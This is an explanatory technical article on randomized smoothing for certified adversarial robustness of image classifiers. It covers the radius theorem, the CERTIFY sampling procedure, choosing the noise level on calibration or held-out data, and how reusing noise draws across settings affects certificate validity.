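# Tuning the parameters of randomized smoothing: calibration data, overfitting and the reporting of certified robustness

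## What is a smoothed classifier and what does its certificate promise?

Randomized smoothing is a method for proving that a classifier's answer cannot change when someone alters its input slightly. The method adds random noise to the input many times, runs an ordinary classifier on each noisy copy, and takes the class that comes up most often. A short calculation converts the size of the majority into a distance, and no alteration smaller than that distance can change the winning class. The distance depends on how much noise is added, which the user is free to choose. Researchers usually choose the amount by trying several values on data. Whether this undermines the proof, or the scores based on it, depends on which data they used and what they claim.

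### Adversarial perturbations and two kinds of defence

The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines adversarial examples as inputs whose classification an attacker can change to a class of the attacker's choosing, often with very little alteration. The inputs are usually images. For example, a person still sees a cat in the altered image, but the classifier returns "truck". An image can be represented as a list x of d numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The attacker adds a second list δ, the perturbation, whose size is measured by its Euclidean length ‖δ‖₂, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A perturbation of length 1.0 could change one pixel by the full 255 steps of an ordinary image file, 100 pixels by 25 steps each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each, according to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen,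 Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), the source of the standard form of the method.

A defence is empirical when the evidence for it consists of attacks that failed. The best-known example is adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the model the correct labels for them. The next attack may still succeed. NIST reports that one pair of researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and that another team circumvented 13 published defences. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, still treat the problem as unsolved after more than a decade of work. They add that the share of test images on which known attacks fail is only an upper bound on true robustness, because nobody can search every perturbation.

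A certified defence comes with a proof, for a given input, that no perturbation below a certain size changes the answer. Counting such proofs gives a lower bound on robustness, whereas testing against attacks gives an upper bound. When Cohen and colleagues wrote, exact verification of neural networks had not scaled beyond about 100,000 activations, and smoothing was the only certified defence that had been made to work on ImageNet, the standard large collection of photographs. Smoothing scales because it uses only the network's outputs, which is why *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) still ranks it as the state of the art in certification. It requires tens or hundreds of thousands of runs of the model for each input, and it loses some accuracy.

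Any study of this kind also has to divide its data into training, validation and test sets. Developers fit the classifier's internal weights on the training data, choose other settings, called hyperparameters, by comparing scores on the validation data, and measure the final score on the test data. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls splitting the data the one simple trick that machine learning depends on, and Fleuret's lecture notes *Proper evaluation protocols* give a separate validation set as the standard strategy for tuning. Keeping the sets separate guards against selection bias. The setting with the best score has probably benefited from chance on those particular examples, so its score overstates how well it will do on others. The amount of noise in randomized smoothing is also a hyperparameter, and the data used to choose it are the calibration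 set, whichever of the three sets they came from.

### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Take any classifier f that assigns a class to an input. This is the base classifier, usually a neural network. Fix a noise level σ, and let ε stand for a list of d independent Gaussian random numbers, each with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f gives most often on noisy copies of the input:

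g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is largest.

The probability of that winning class is called the top-class probability, p_A. If f returns "cat" on 99% of all possible noisy copies of a picture x, then g(x) is "cat" and p_A is 0.99. Despite the word "randomized", g is a fixed function, because the probabilities are defined over the whole noise distribution and don't depend on any particular sample.

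Lecuyer and colleagues first proved that a classifier built this way resists small perturbations, and Li and colleagues improved the bound. Cohen and colleagues found the best possible one. In its two-class form their theorem runs as follows. If p_A is greater than one half, then g(x + δ) = g(x) for every perturbation δ shorter than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. The certified radius, R, grows with the noise level and with the size of the majority, but heavier noise also makes f's answers less consistent, which shrinks the majority.

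The proof looks for the worst base classifier that fits the facts. Suppose all we know about f is that it returns class A with probability p_A when the noise centres on x. An attacker moves the centre to x + δ. Which f, among all those consistent with what we know, loses the most votes for A? It is the one that returns A on the points that become relatively rarest after the move. For two Gaussians of equal spread, the ratio of the new density to the old at a point z is an exponential function of δᵀz, so it depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ. The worst f therefore returns A on everything behind a flat boundary at right angles to δ and some other class on everything beyond it. In other words it is a linear classifier. (The general result behind this step is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, from the theory of hypothesis tests.)

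The rest is arithmetic. For the half behind the boundary to have probability p_A, the boundary must lie at distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. Moving the centre towards it by ‖δ‖₂ leaves class A with probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ),

which exceeds one half exactly when ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Every other f consistent with p_A does at least as well, so the radius holds for all of them.

The argument makes no assumptions about f's architecture or training. The bound is also tight, because for any perturbation longer than R, the linear classifier just described has the same p_A but changes its answer. For a particular network, the true robust distance may be much greater than R. Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier whose smoothed version gives the same answer everywhere, although the theorem certifies only an arbitrarily small radius.

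With more than two classes, a finer formula is R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_B is the probability of the runner-up. Setting p_B to its largest possible value, 1 − p_A, gives the two-class radius, which never exceeds the finer one, as *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes. If p_A is 0.99, p_B is 0.007 and σ is 0.5, the two-class radius is 1.163 and the finer one is 1.196. The two-class formula is weakest when f spreads its votes over many classes, because a class can then win with less than half of them, in which case the formula certifies nothing.

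A network trained only on clean images tends to misclassify noisy ones, which makes p_A low and the radius small or absent. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained each base classifier on images with Gaussian noise at the same σ that they later used for smoothing. With this method, trying another noise level requires training another network.

### How CERTIFY estimates the radius

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Their procedure, CERTIFY, has been adopted by most later work. It takes the base classifier, the noise level, an input and three numbers, which default to n₀ = 100, n = 100,000 and α = 0.001.

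1. Draw n₀ noisy copies of the input, run f on each, and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Draw n fresh noisy copies and count how many of them, k, f assigns to the candidate class.
3. From k and n, compute a lower confidence bound L on the probability of the candidate class, one that exceeds the true probability in at most a share α of runs.
4. If L is greater than one half, return the candidate class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(L). Otherwise abstain.

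Step 2 uses fresh draws to avoid selection bias. If the same draws both picked the class and measured its support, a class could be picked by luck, and the same luck would inflate its measured support. Fresh draws keep the selection separate from the measurement, as a validation set does. A wrong candidate in step 1 usually only wastes a run, because a class with a true probability of one half or less can pass step 4 only if L exceeds that probability, which happens with probability at most α.

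Step 3 usually uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) defines the bound L as the value of p at which the probability of k or more successes in n independent trials equals α. For any smaller p, a count of k or more would be even less likely. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, shows that the bound is conservative because a count can take only n + 1 values and the error rate can equal α exactly for only a few values of p. Voráček's randomized variant removes this conservatism and certifies slightly larger radii.

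Suppose the input is a photograph of a cat and σ is 0.5. Of the first 100 noisy copies, f labels 96 "cat", 3 "dog" and 1 "fox", so the candidate is "cat". The procedure does not use these copies again. Of the 100,000 fresh copies, f labels 99,000 "cat", an observed share of 0.99. Solving the binomial equation with α = 0.001 gives L ≈ 0.9890. Because L is above one half, the procedure returns "cat". Φ⁻¹(0.9890) is about 2.29, so the radius is 0.5 × 2.29, or about 1.145. Using the observed share instead of L would have given 1.163, so allowing for sampling error reduces the radius by less than 0.02.

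If L is a true lower bound, the worst-case formula also guarantees a minimum probability for "cat" at each distance inside the radius. At a distance of 1.0 from the photograph, this minimum is Φ(2.29 − 2), or about 0.61. At 1.145 it falls to one half, so the proof does not guarantee the prediction "cat" beyond that distance.

Suppose "cat" wins only 50,300 of the 100,000 fresh votes on a harder photograph. L is then about 0.498, which is below 0.5, so the procedure abstains. The smoothed classifier may well return "cat" here, but the sample doesn't establish this with the required confidence. With these settings, a class needs roughly 50,490 votes to get a certified radius.

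The failure probability α describes the procedure, not any one radius. Over many runs at α = 0.001, at most one in a thousand produces a lower bound L above the true probability, but this does not show whether the L from a particular run is too high. Voráček points out that someone who gets a disappointing bound after 100,000 draws cannot draw more and test again at the same α, because the first test has already used up the allowed failure probability. If two tests are each run at 0.001 and the better result is kept, the probability of failure can reach 0.002.

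The certificate does not guarantee that the predicted class is correct. A picture of a dog can earn a radius of 1.145 around the answer "cat". The certificate also applies to g, the ideal classifier with exact probabilities, which nobody can run. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack*, stress that a deployed system takes a majority vote over a finite sample, so its answer near a boundary can differ from one call to the next. Cohen and colleagues handle this with a separate prediction routine that abstains when the vote is close. On ImageNet, it abstained on 12% of test images with 100 draws and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can still make the routine abstain often, but the chance of making it return a different class is no higher than the failure probability.

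### The ceiling on the radius

Sampling also caps the radius, however good the network is. Suppose f returns "cat" on every one of the n draws. The chance of that under a true probability p is pⁿ, and setting pⁿ = α gives L = α^(1/n). No outcome can produce a higher bound, so no input can receive a radius above

σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

With α = 0.001 and n = 100,000, α^(1/n) is about 0.99993 and the ceiling is about 3.81σ. The ceiling rises very slowly with the number of certification draws n, from 1.50σ at 100 draws to 2.46σ at 1,000, 3.20σ at 10,000 and 4.35σ at a million. Cohen and colleagues say that certifying 4σ takes around 100,000 draws, but this is a rounded figure and the formula gives about 218,000.

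When p_A is close to 1, small differences in p_A produce large differences in radius. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, compute that raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 lengthens the radius from 2.3σ to 3.0σ, the same gain as raising p_A from 0.5, where the radius is zero, to 0.76.

### Scores for a whole test set

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that g classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Computing it therefore requires labels, which CERTIFY does not need. At r = 0 it is the ordinary accuracy of the smoothed classifier. Cohen and colleagues measured it at four noise levels on the full test set of CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. The ceilings in the table follow from the formula above.

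| σ | Ceiling | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.50 | 1.91 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 1.00 | 3.81 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

The zeros appear where the radius is above the ceiling. At σ = 0.25, a quarter of the images are certified at radius 0.75, but none can be certified at 1.0. No row is best at every radius, so someone has to choose σ. The ceiling is also useful for checking published numbers. The summary table in the same paper lists 19% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 2.0 for σ = 0.50, which is above the ceiling of 1.91. The detailed results in the appendix give 0.00 for that setting and 0.19 for σ = 1.00, so the summary evidently has the wrong noise level.

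Strictly, these figures are approximate certified accuracies, since each certificate has a probability of up to α of being false. Cohen and colleagues derive a correction for this. They measured 49% at radius 0.5 on a subsample of 500 ImageNet images, and after the correction, the true certified accuracy on those images is at least 48.0%, with 99.9% confidence. They judged the difference negligible and reported the uncorrected numbers.

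Because the curves for different models cross, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, added a single-number summary, the average certified radius (ACR). It is the mean certified radius over the test set, with misclassified inputs counted as zero, and it equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. For example, a model might classify two of four images correctly, with radii 1.2 and 0.6, misclassify one with a radius of 0.9, and abstain on the last. Its ACR is then (1.2 + 0.6 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.45, while its certified accuracy is 50% at radius 0.5 and 25% at radius 1.0. On CIFAR-10, the models of Cohen and colleagues have ACRs of 0.416, 0.491 and 0.458 at σ = 0.25, 0.50 and 1.00, so tuning for ACR selects σ = 0.50, whereas tuning for ordinary accuracy selects a lower value. Sun and colleagues argue that the field should abandon ACR because gains on easy inputs raise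 it far more than gains on hard ones.

### Three claims that tuning can affect

A paper on randomized smoothing typically makes claims of three different kinds, and the choice of σ bears on each in its own way.

The certificate guarantees that g's prediction at a single input x stays the same within distance R of x, with a failure probability of at most α over the noise draws. This pointwise guarantee requires no label, test set or assumption about where x came from. Tuning can invalidate it only by violating an assumption of the theorem or the binomial argument, for example if someone looks at the final noise draws for x before choosing σ.

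When a paper reports 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, readers take the figure to describe images of that kind in general, not just the 500 in the sample. Even with no tuning, a sample of 500 leaves a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points either way at 95% confidence, several times the correction for false certificates. Using the same 500 images to choose σ adds selection bias, which can occur even when every certificate is sound, because a proof about an image in the sample doesn't cover images outside it.

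Ranking two training procedures by certified robustness depends on the difference between their scores, so a bias that inflates both equally cancels out. Unequal treatment can distort the ranking, for example when the developers of a new method try twenty noise levels but take the rival's score from an old paper that tried three. Different sampling settings can have the same effect even without tuning. At σ = 0.25, a model certified with 10,000 draws cannot score above zero at radius 0.9, but the same model can with 100,000 draws.

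## How are the smoothing parameters tuned?

Most of the tuning concerns the noise level σ, which limits the radius that can be certified and determines how hard the base classifier's task is. There are several other settings, and some take much less computation to change than others. Changing the number of certification draws only requires rerunning CERTIFY, whereas changing σ usually requires training another network.

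### The settings

σ enters twice, as the noise in training and as the noise in certification. Only the certification value appears in the radius formula, but the training value affects how well f copes with it.

Adversarial training adds more settings. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) search for a perturbation of each training image that lowers the smoothed classifier's support for the correct label, then train f on noisy copies of the perturbed image. The new settings include the maximum perturbation length, the number of search steps and the number of noise samples used to guide the search. Their CIFAR-10 grid had 640 combinations, from four noise levels, four maximum perturbation lengths, four sample counts, and two attack algorithms with five step counts each. Increasing the maximum perturbation length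 lowered certified accuracy at small radii and raised it at large ones, the same trade-off that σ controls. Models trained with more noise samples tended to have higher certified accuracy, but each sample requires another pass through the network. At radius 0.5, the best model for that radius had a certified accuracy of 58%, up from Cohen and colleagues' 43%.

The shape of the noise can also be chosen. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) compared Gaussian noise with many alternatives, matching their variances so that σ meant the same thing for each. None of the alternatives beat the Gaussian against Euclidean perturbations. Uniform noise did best against perturbations measured by the sum of absolute changes, certifying 55% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, compared with 48% for the previous best method, which used Laplace noise.

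Some developers put a denoiser, a network that removes noise, in front of an ordinary classifier and treat the pair as f, rather than training f on noisy images. They must then set the denoiser to match σ. A diffusion model, for instance, works in numbered steps, and its input at step t should be the clean image multiplied by √a plus noise of variance 1 − a, where a is a known number for that step. Multiplying x + ε by √a produces this mixture when σ² = (1 − a)/a, with σ measured on the diffusion model's pixel scale. The natural choice of t is therefore the step whose a satisfies this equation.

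The number of draws n and the failure probability α involve much less of a trade-off. A larger n lengthens the typical radius, and its only drawback is the added computing time. Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy is not very sensitive to α. In the earlier example of a photograph with 99,000 votes for "cat", cutting α from 0.001 to 0.0001 shortens the radius by about 0.003. Researchers mostly keep the conventional values and concentrate on σ and the training method.

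### Choosing σ for a target radius

The target radius should come from the attack the developer worries about. Salman and colleagues wanted to defend against attackers who can change every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by up to 2 steps out of 255. Such a change has a Euclidean length of at most 2√3072/255, or about 0.435, so they picked the model with the highest certified accuracy at that radius.

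An input reaches radius r when σΦ⁻¹(p_A) is at least r, which means p_A is at least Φ(r/σ). The table lists this requirement for r = 0.5 alongside the accuracies Cohen and colleagues measured. Its vote counts allow for sampling error at n = 100,000 and α = 0.001.

| σ | p_A needed | Votes needed | CIFAR-10: certified at 0.5 | CIFAR-10: clean | ImageNet: certified at 0.5 | ImageNet: clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
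| 0.12 | 0.99998 | out of reach | 0% | 83% | – | – |
| 0.25 | 0.977 | about 97,870 | 42% | 77% | 49% | 67% |
| 0.50 | 0.841 | about 84,490 | 43% | 66% | 46% | 57% |
| 1.00 | 0.691 | about 69,600 | 34% | 47% | 38% | 44% |

To certify a radius of 0.5, f may misclassify only one noisy copy in 44 at σ = 0.25, but almost one in six at σ = 0.5. The copies at σ = 0.5 are noisier, though, and so harder to classify. On CIFAR-10 the two effects nearly cancel, and the one-point difference is within rounding and sampling error. The largest certifiable radius, 3.81σ, is below 0.5 for any σ under about 0.13, including σ = 0.12.

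Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 therefore hardly distinguishes σ = 0.25 from σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, although clean accuracy (accuracy on unperturbed images) is 11 points lower at σ = 0.5. This is the reason to set a minimum clean accuracy as well as a target radius. Labels matter too, because a developer who maximised the average radius on unlabelled images would drift towards arbitrarily wide noise. Yang and colleagues point out that such noise would be optimal if robustness were the only goal, and the smoothed classifier would then give roughly the same answer everywhere.

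A floor on overall accuracy can still hide low accuracy on some classes. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) gives a theoretical argument that smoothing can open a drastic gap between the accuracies of different classes, even when the model was trained with noise, and it therefore recommends limiting large values of σ. A developer could add a floor for the worst class, but this would require a larger sample. Five hundred images spread evenly over ten classes leave 50 per class, and an accuracy of 66% measured on 50 images has a standard error of nearly 7 percentage points.

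Solving the same condition for σ gives an inverse rule:

σ = r/Φ⁻¹(p),

where p is the lower bound that the developer counts on. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, set p to the most optimistic value possible, the bound that follows when all n votes agree. Their perturbations were fog, blur and other common corruptions of CIFAR-10 images. They had trained a generative model to produce these from a list of numbers, and they added the smoothing noise to that list instead of to the pixels. Their target radii were 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the corruptions' size on this scale. With 10,000 draws Φ⁻¹(p) is 3.20, so the rule gave σ = 0.84, 1.22 and 3.19.

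This version of the rule yields the smallest σ that can reach the target, and their results suggest that it is a poor choice for certified accuracy. An image reaches the target only if all 10,000 votes agree. At radius 2.7, σ = 0.84 certified 34.7% of test images, while σ = 1.22 certified 66.1% with no loss of clean accuracy. At radius 3.9, σ = 1.22 certified 15.3% and σ = 3.19 certified 39.4%, though here clean accuracy fell from 94.0% to 86.7%. At radius 10.2, σ = 3.19 certified nothing. (Wong and Kolter also list 86.7% certified at 2.7 for σ = 3.19. This equals the model's clean accuracy exactly and may be a copying slip.)

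The rule also makes σ depend on the number of draws. In an experiment on changes of lighting, Wong and Kolter chose σ = 6.90 for a maximum radius of 17. The radius is 2.46 times σ, which corresponds to 1,000 draws. With 100,000 draws, the same rule would have given σ = 4.46.

A less optimistic p gives more useful candidates for σ. For r = 0.5, p = 0.99 gives σ = 0.21, p = 0.9 gives 0.39 and p = 0.75 gives 0.74. But the p that f actually achieves depends on σ, so the rule can only suggest values to try, and finding the best one requires data.

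### A calibration procedure

The following procedure keeps the choice of σ separate from the final measurement.

1. Fix the target radius r, the floor on clean accuracy, a grid of noise levels, n and α.
2. Put the test set aside. Divide the other labelled data into a part for fitting networks and a part for calibration.
3. Strike out every σ below r/Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)), which cannot reach r.
4. For each remaining σ, train a base classifier on the fitting part with noise at that σ.
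5. Run CERTIFY on the calibration images and compute clean accuracy and certified accuracy at r.
6. Discard each σ that misses the floor. Among the rest take the highest certified accuracy at r, and if several are within sampling error of each other, take the one with the best clean accuracy.
7. Freeze σ, the network's weights, n and α.
8. Certify the test set once, with fresh noise, and report the result.

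If r = 0.5, the floor is 70% and the calibration scores for the four CIFAR-10 noise levels are like those in the table, step 3 removes σ = 0.12 and the floor removes σ = 0.50 and σ = 1.00, leaving σ = 0.25. With a floor of 60%, σ = 0.50 would also remain and would score one point higher than σ = 0.25, but the tie-break in step 6 would still choose σ = 0.25.

The grid of σ values should suit the resolution of the images. Cohen and colleagues prove that a smoothed classifier for small images can be converted into one for images of twice the height and width that makes the same predictions with twice the certified radius. The construction averages each two-by-two block of pixels, which halves the standard deviation of the noise, so σ can be twice as large for the larger images. A grid that works for the 32-by-32 images of CIFAR-10 may therefore be too low for ImageNet photographs.

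Slow certification limits the size of the calibration sample. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. For each σ, the full CIFAR-10 test set would take about 42 hours and the full ImageNet validation set of 50,000 images would take 64 days, which helps to explain why they certified every hundredth ImageNet image. Calibrating four noise levels on 500 CIFAR-10 images takes a little over 8 hours, and calibrating three on 500 ImageNet images takes 46 hours.

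In a sample of 500 images, a certified accuracy of 42% has a standard error of 2.2 points. A sample that size will usually show that σ = 1.00 is worse than σ = 0.25, but not whether 0.25 or 0.50 is better. But choosing the worse of two nearly equal values lowers certified accuracy by only about a point. Clean accuracy takes much less computation to measure. Cohen and colleagues' prediction routine took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image with 100 draws, so a developer can check the clean-accuracy floor on thousands of images.

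Another way to save time is to calibrate with fewer draws than the final certification will use, but this biases the choice towards larger σ. With 1,000 draws, an image at σ = 0.25 needs about 99.1% of the votes to reach radius 0.5, compared with 97.9% at 100,000 draws. At σ = 0.50 the requirement rises from 84.5% to about 87.7%. Although this is a larger rise in percentage points, it cuts the share of wrong votes allowed by only a fifth, compared with more than half at σ = 0.25. With 1,000 draws, no image can reach radius 0.5 if σ is below 0.20.

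A developer can reduce this distortion by computing the bound from the short run's vote shares as if n were 100,000. Cohen and colleagues used a similar projection to plot the effect of n, holding the vote shares constant. Calibration only requires ranking the noise levels, so the projected radii are useful even though they are not certificates. The projection is unreliable near the ceiling, where 1,000 unanimous votes are weak evidence that 100,000 would be unanimous.

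### Training at one noise level and certifying at another

Step 4 also takes a lot of computation. Each of Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet networks took about three days to train on four graphics cards. Training one network and certifying it at several noise levels would avoid most of this computation.

Cohen and colleagues held the certification noise at 0.50 and varied the training noise. Certified accuracy was lower whenever the two differed, and training with too little noise seemed worse than training with too much. They plot the results as curves but don't tabulate the losses in accuracy.

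Geometry explains why a mismatch between training noise and smoothing noise hurts. In d dimensions, the length of a Gaussian noise vector is almost always close to σ√d. For CIFAR-10, where d is 3,072, that is about 13.9 at σ = 0.25 and 27.7 at σ = 0.50, with a spread of a few tenths. Training at 0.25 therefore includes practically no images as noisy as those the network must classify at 0.50, and training at 0.50 includes practically none as clean as those at 0.25. The geometry doesn't explain why too little training noise is worse than too much. Perhaps a network trained on heavy noise relies on coarse features, which lighter noise leaves intact, while one trained on light noise relies on details that heavy noise destroys.

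If a developer trains one network at σ = 0.50 and tests it at every σ on the grid, the comparison favours values near 0.50, even if another σ would do better with a network trained at that σ. Hase, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness*, ran a sweep of this kind on CIFAR-10 with a small network and 1,000 draws. Accuracy and radius still traded off against each other, and the researchers expect fixed training noise to work well only for certification noise close to it. They instead draw a new training noise level between 0 and 1 for each image and give the network that level as an extra input. They designed this method for choosing σ separately for each input, but it would also let a developer compare shared noise levels after a single training run. Before relying on that comparison, the developer should check the network's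 results at the best σ against those of a network trained at that σ alone.

A mismatch can also arise by accident from the scale of the pixels. Many image networks expect standardised inputs, with each colour channel divided by its standard deviation, which is about 0.2 on CIFAR-10. Noise with σ = 0.25 added after standardisation therefore has a σ of about 0.05 in original pixel units. Cohen and colleagues add the noise first and make standardisation the first layer of f, so σ and the radius are both in original pixel units.

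### Calibrating on training data or on held-out data

Step 2 holds out some training data so that the calibration images are new to the network. The held-out share can be small. Wong and Kolter used 1,000 images, one fiftieth of the CIFAR-10 training set. (It is unclear which data supplied the percentiles behind their σ, because they label the table as validation data but describe its maximum as a test-set figure.) Calibrating on the training images would avoid the need to hold any out.

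But f has been fitted to those images. Training with noise gives the network a fresh noisy copy of each image in every pass through the data, always with the correct label. After 400 passes, the number that Hase and colleagues used, the network has been trained on 400 noisy copies of each image. CERTIFY then draws new noise but centres it on the same image. A flexible network will return the learned label there more reliably than around a similar image that was not in the training data, so p_A will be higher.

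The certificates for the training images are still valid, but the share of training images certified at radius 0.5 is higher than the share of new images that would be certified at that radius.

Calibration on training images can still select the best σ even though it overstates certified accuracy. If the overstatement were 10 points at every σ, the ranking would not change. The choice shifts towards small σ only if the overstatement is larger there. Suppose that certified accuracy on new images is 42% at σ = 0.25 and 43% at σ = 0.50, and that training images overstate these figures by 15 and 8 points. The training scores are then 57% and 51%, so calibration selects σ = 0.25, although σ = 0.50 is slightly better on new images.

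Some evidence suggests that the gap between training and test accuracy shrinks as noise grows. *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* (2020) describes an experiment on a dataset with random labels, which a network can learn only by memorising individual examples. More noise narrowed the gap but considerably reduced accuracy. The paper also proves that beyond a critical noise level, smoothing rules out some previously achievable labellings of the training data.

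The certification threshold may add to the effect. Suppose fitting raises p_A by 0.035 at both noise levels. At σ = 0.25, a rise from 0.95 to 0.985 increases the radius from 0.41 to 0.54, which passes the target of 0.5. At σ = 0.50, a rise from 0.80 to 0.835 increases it from 0.42 to 0.49, still below the target.

Both points are open to doubt. The experiment with random labels measured accuracy, not certified accuracy, and ordinary labels leave much less to memorise. The usual noise levels may also be too low to prevent memorisation. If two training images with different labels are at distance D, the best possible classifier tells their noisy copies apart with probability Φ(D/(2σ)). If the colour values of two CIFAR-10 images typically differ by 0.18, or 46 of 255 steps, D is about 10, and even at σ = 1.00 this probability is Φ(5), or practically 1. Noise at these levels may make memorisation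 slower or harder for a real network, but it doesn't make it impossible for such a pair.

The floor on clean accuracy can instead lead training-set calibration to choose too large a σ, because fitting also inflates clean accuracy on the training images. For example, a network at σ = 0.50 might classify 75% of its training images correctly but only 66% of new images. It would then pass a floor of 70% that it should fail, and would be chosen if it had the highest certified accuracy.

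So the claim that training data favour too small a σ is plausible but unproven when certified accuracy is the only criterion, and with a floor the direction of the effect is uncertain. Comparing certified accuracy on training and test images across noise levels could settle the question, but no one seems to have published such a comparison. Wong and Kolter report little overfitting during adversarial training and say that validation data always selected the final network. This shows only that further training did not hurt validation performance; there could still be a large gap between training and validation scores.

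Someone who already has CIFAR-10 networks trained at four noise levels could run the missing experiment by certifying 500 training images at each level and comparing the results with existing test scores. The certification would take about 8 hours in total at Cohen and colleagues' speed. Until someone does this, held-out data are the safer choice, because setting aside only 1,000 images removes a bias of unknown size and direction.

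## Does tuning a shared noise level make the certificates invalid?

As long as every input uses the same σ, the radius formula is correct whether the developer chose σ on held-out images, training images or the test set. Held-out images protect the accuracy score from overfitting. Tuning can still undermine the certificates if the developer chose σ after looking at the noise draws that CERTIFY uses to estimate p_A.

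### The theorem holds for any fixed σ

The radius theorem holds for every base classifier f (even a random function, as Cohen and colleagues state it) and every positive σ, so it holds for whichever σ a developer picks, whatever the reason.

Suppose the exact p_A for one photograph is 0.99 at σ = 0.25, 0.95 at σ = 0.50 and 0.80 at σ = 1.00. The certified radii are then 0.58, 0.82 and 0.84. All three certificates are true, each for a different smoothed classifier, so choosing the largest radius does not make its certificate invalid. A developer who publishes the radius of 0.84 must deploy the classifier with σ = 1.00, because that radius does not apply to the other two.

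The certificates are valid even if a developer trains f on the test images and then picks the σ with the highest certified accuracy on them. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius around a test image still can't change the prediction. But that accuracy can't be used to estimate certified accuracy on new images.

The proof compares the votes around x with the votes around x + δ, so f and σ must be the same at both points. A shared σ meets this condition however it was chosen.

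### What goes wrong when noise draws are reused

With exact probabilities, then, selecting σ would not make the certificates invalid. But CERTIFY uses the lower bound L, which has a probability of at most α of being too high. If the developer chooses σ before drawing the noise, this limit holds whichever σ they choose.

Suppose a developer certifies 10,000 test images at K = 8 noise levels, each with α = 0.001, and publishes the best of the eight results from the same draws. For any one image, each of the eight bounds has a chance of up to α of being too high, so the chance that at least one is too high is at most the sum, Kα, or 0.008 (the union bound). Choosing the best result favours lucky draws, so the developer can guarantee only Kα for the published bound. Over 10,000 images, the limit on the expected number of false certificates rises from 10 to 80.

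How close the true number comes to 80 depends on whether the developer selects separately for each image or once for the whole test set. Someone who runs CERTIFY eight times at the same σ and keeps the largest radius for each image publishes a false bound whenever any of the eight is false, so the expected number of false certificates can reach 79.7. Choosing one σ for the whole test set does much less harm, because the choice is only among eight complete sets of certificates. If the eight sets come from independent draws, even the one with the most false certificates would contain only about 15 on average. For a single image, the upper limit on the probability of a false certificate is still Kα, because the union bound covers any selection rule, including one that looks at that image alone.

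The overstatement is also small. For the cat photograph with p_A = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, one run typically gives a radius of 1.145, and the largest of eight runs is typically about 1.153, still below the true radius of 1.163.

### Fresh draws or a stricter level

One remedy is to freeze σ after the selection, discard the earlier draws and certify again with fresh noise. The images can stay the same. This restores the original α but requires one more run, which takes about 42 hours on the full CIFAR-10 test set at Cohen and colleagues' speed, on top of 333 hours for the eight selection runs. A developer who calibrated on other images needs no extra run, because the final run is the first to add noise to the test images. A program that resets its random-number generator to the same seed before every run may repeat the old draws instead of producing fresh noise.

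The other remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which certifies every setting at level α/K so that the K failure probabilities add up to α. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* notes that this is valid even when the tests depend on each other. The eight runs may therefore share the same noise vectors, rescaled to each σ. The table shows how much the correction weakens the certificates at n = 100,000. Its last column gives the radius for the cat photograph with 99,000 votes.

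| Settings K | Expected false certificates in 10,000, uncorrected limit | Corrected level α/K | Corrected ceiling | Corrected radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.001 | 3.81σ | 1.145 |
| 8 | 80 | 0.000125 | 3.75σ | 1.142 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.00001 | 3.68σ | 1.138 |

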